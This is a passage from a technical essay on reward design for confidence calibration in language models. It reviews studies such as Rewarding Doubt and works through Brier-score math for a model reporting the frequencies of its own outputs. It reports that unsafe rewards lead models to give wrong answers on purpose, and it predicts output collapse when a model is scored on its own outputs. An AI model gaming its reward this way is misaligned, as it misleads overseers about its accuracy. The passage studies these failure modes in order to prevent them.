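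*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem. A reward that makes honest confidence optimal must also be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one when confidence is close to 0. If the Brier penalty counts $k$ times as much as the correctness reward, a right answer with no confidence gets $1-k$ and a wrong one gets 0, so $k$ must be at most 1. A logarithmic penalty can be safe if the reward for correctness depends on confidence, for example if the total reward is $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues found that unsafe rewards can lead models to answer some questions wrongly on purpose in practical datasets as well, while safe rewards were resistant to this.

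In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converted to $c$. They treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence, so the model couldn't exploit the reward by changing its answer. The reward is $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, with limits that keep it finite when $c$ is 0 or 1.

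On trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and left accuracy at 63.1%. The model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 59% to 86%. Some of the improvement carried over to medical questions, where the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but on commonsense questions the error barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. When Damani and colleagues tried a similar restriction with a Brier reward, accuracy also held up, and the calibration error on the paragraph questions was 0.08.

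### If the scored event is the model's own output

A model scored on its own outputs can gain by becoming more predictable, and the formula for the score shows how training would bring this about. Suppose a model states weights $w$ and then produces output $i$ in a separate run. The negative of the Brier loss is

$$-\sum_j(w_j-\delta_{ij})^2=2w_i-\sum_j w_j^2-1,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for the output that occurred and 0 for the rest. Once the report is fixed, only the term $2w_i$ depends on the output. If training also rewards the outputs with this score, it favors whichever output has the highest weight. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model does best by always giving the first answer, and the best report then moves to 1, 0 and 0.

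None of these training studies applied a proper score to a model's own output frequencies, so they don't directly test this prediction. The nearest evidence is the run with only a Brier penalty. The model controlled the scored event in that run too, because it could give wrong answers, and it made the event completely predictable. A reward for correctness can prevent this, but prompts such as "Name a fruit" have no right answer to reward.

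Another change would be to use the witness advantage with the model's own weights in place of the target. Output $i$ would then get a reward of approximately $2(w_i-\pi_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight the model reports for it and $\pi_i$ is how frequently the model produces it. Subtracting $\pi_i$ lowers an output's reward as it becomes more common, and all the rewards reach zero when the frequencies equal the weights. Outputs would therefore follow the report instead of collapsing onto its top answer. But if training can also change the report, this reward doesn't penalize collapse, and neither does the Brier divergence.

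A training method for accurate self-reports could instead borrow the design of *Rewarding Doubt*. A frozen copy of the model would answer the prompt in fresh conversations, and only the report would earn a reward:

$$-\sum_a\bigl(w(a)-\hat\pi(a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat\pi(a)$ is the share of the frozen copy's runs that gave answer $a$. Noise in these runs doesn't change which report is best on average, so even one run per report would work in principle, though training would be slower. The method needs no outside labels, and short answers would make it practical to score a complete list.

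The same parameters produce the reports and the answers, so training the reports could accidentally shift the output frequencies, even though no reward depends on the new outputs. The stable accuracy in *Rewarding Doubt* is encouraging but doesn't rule out such a shift, because a model can change how often it gives each answer and still be right equally often. A tester would have to remeasure the trained model's output frequencies and compare its reports with the new values rather than the frozen copy's.
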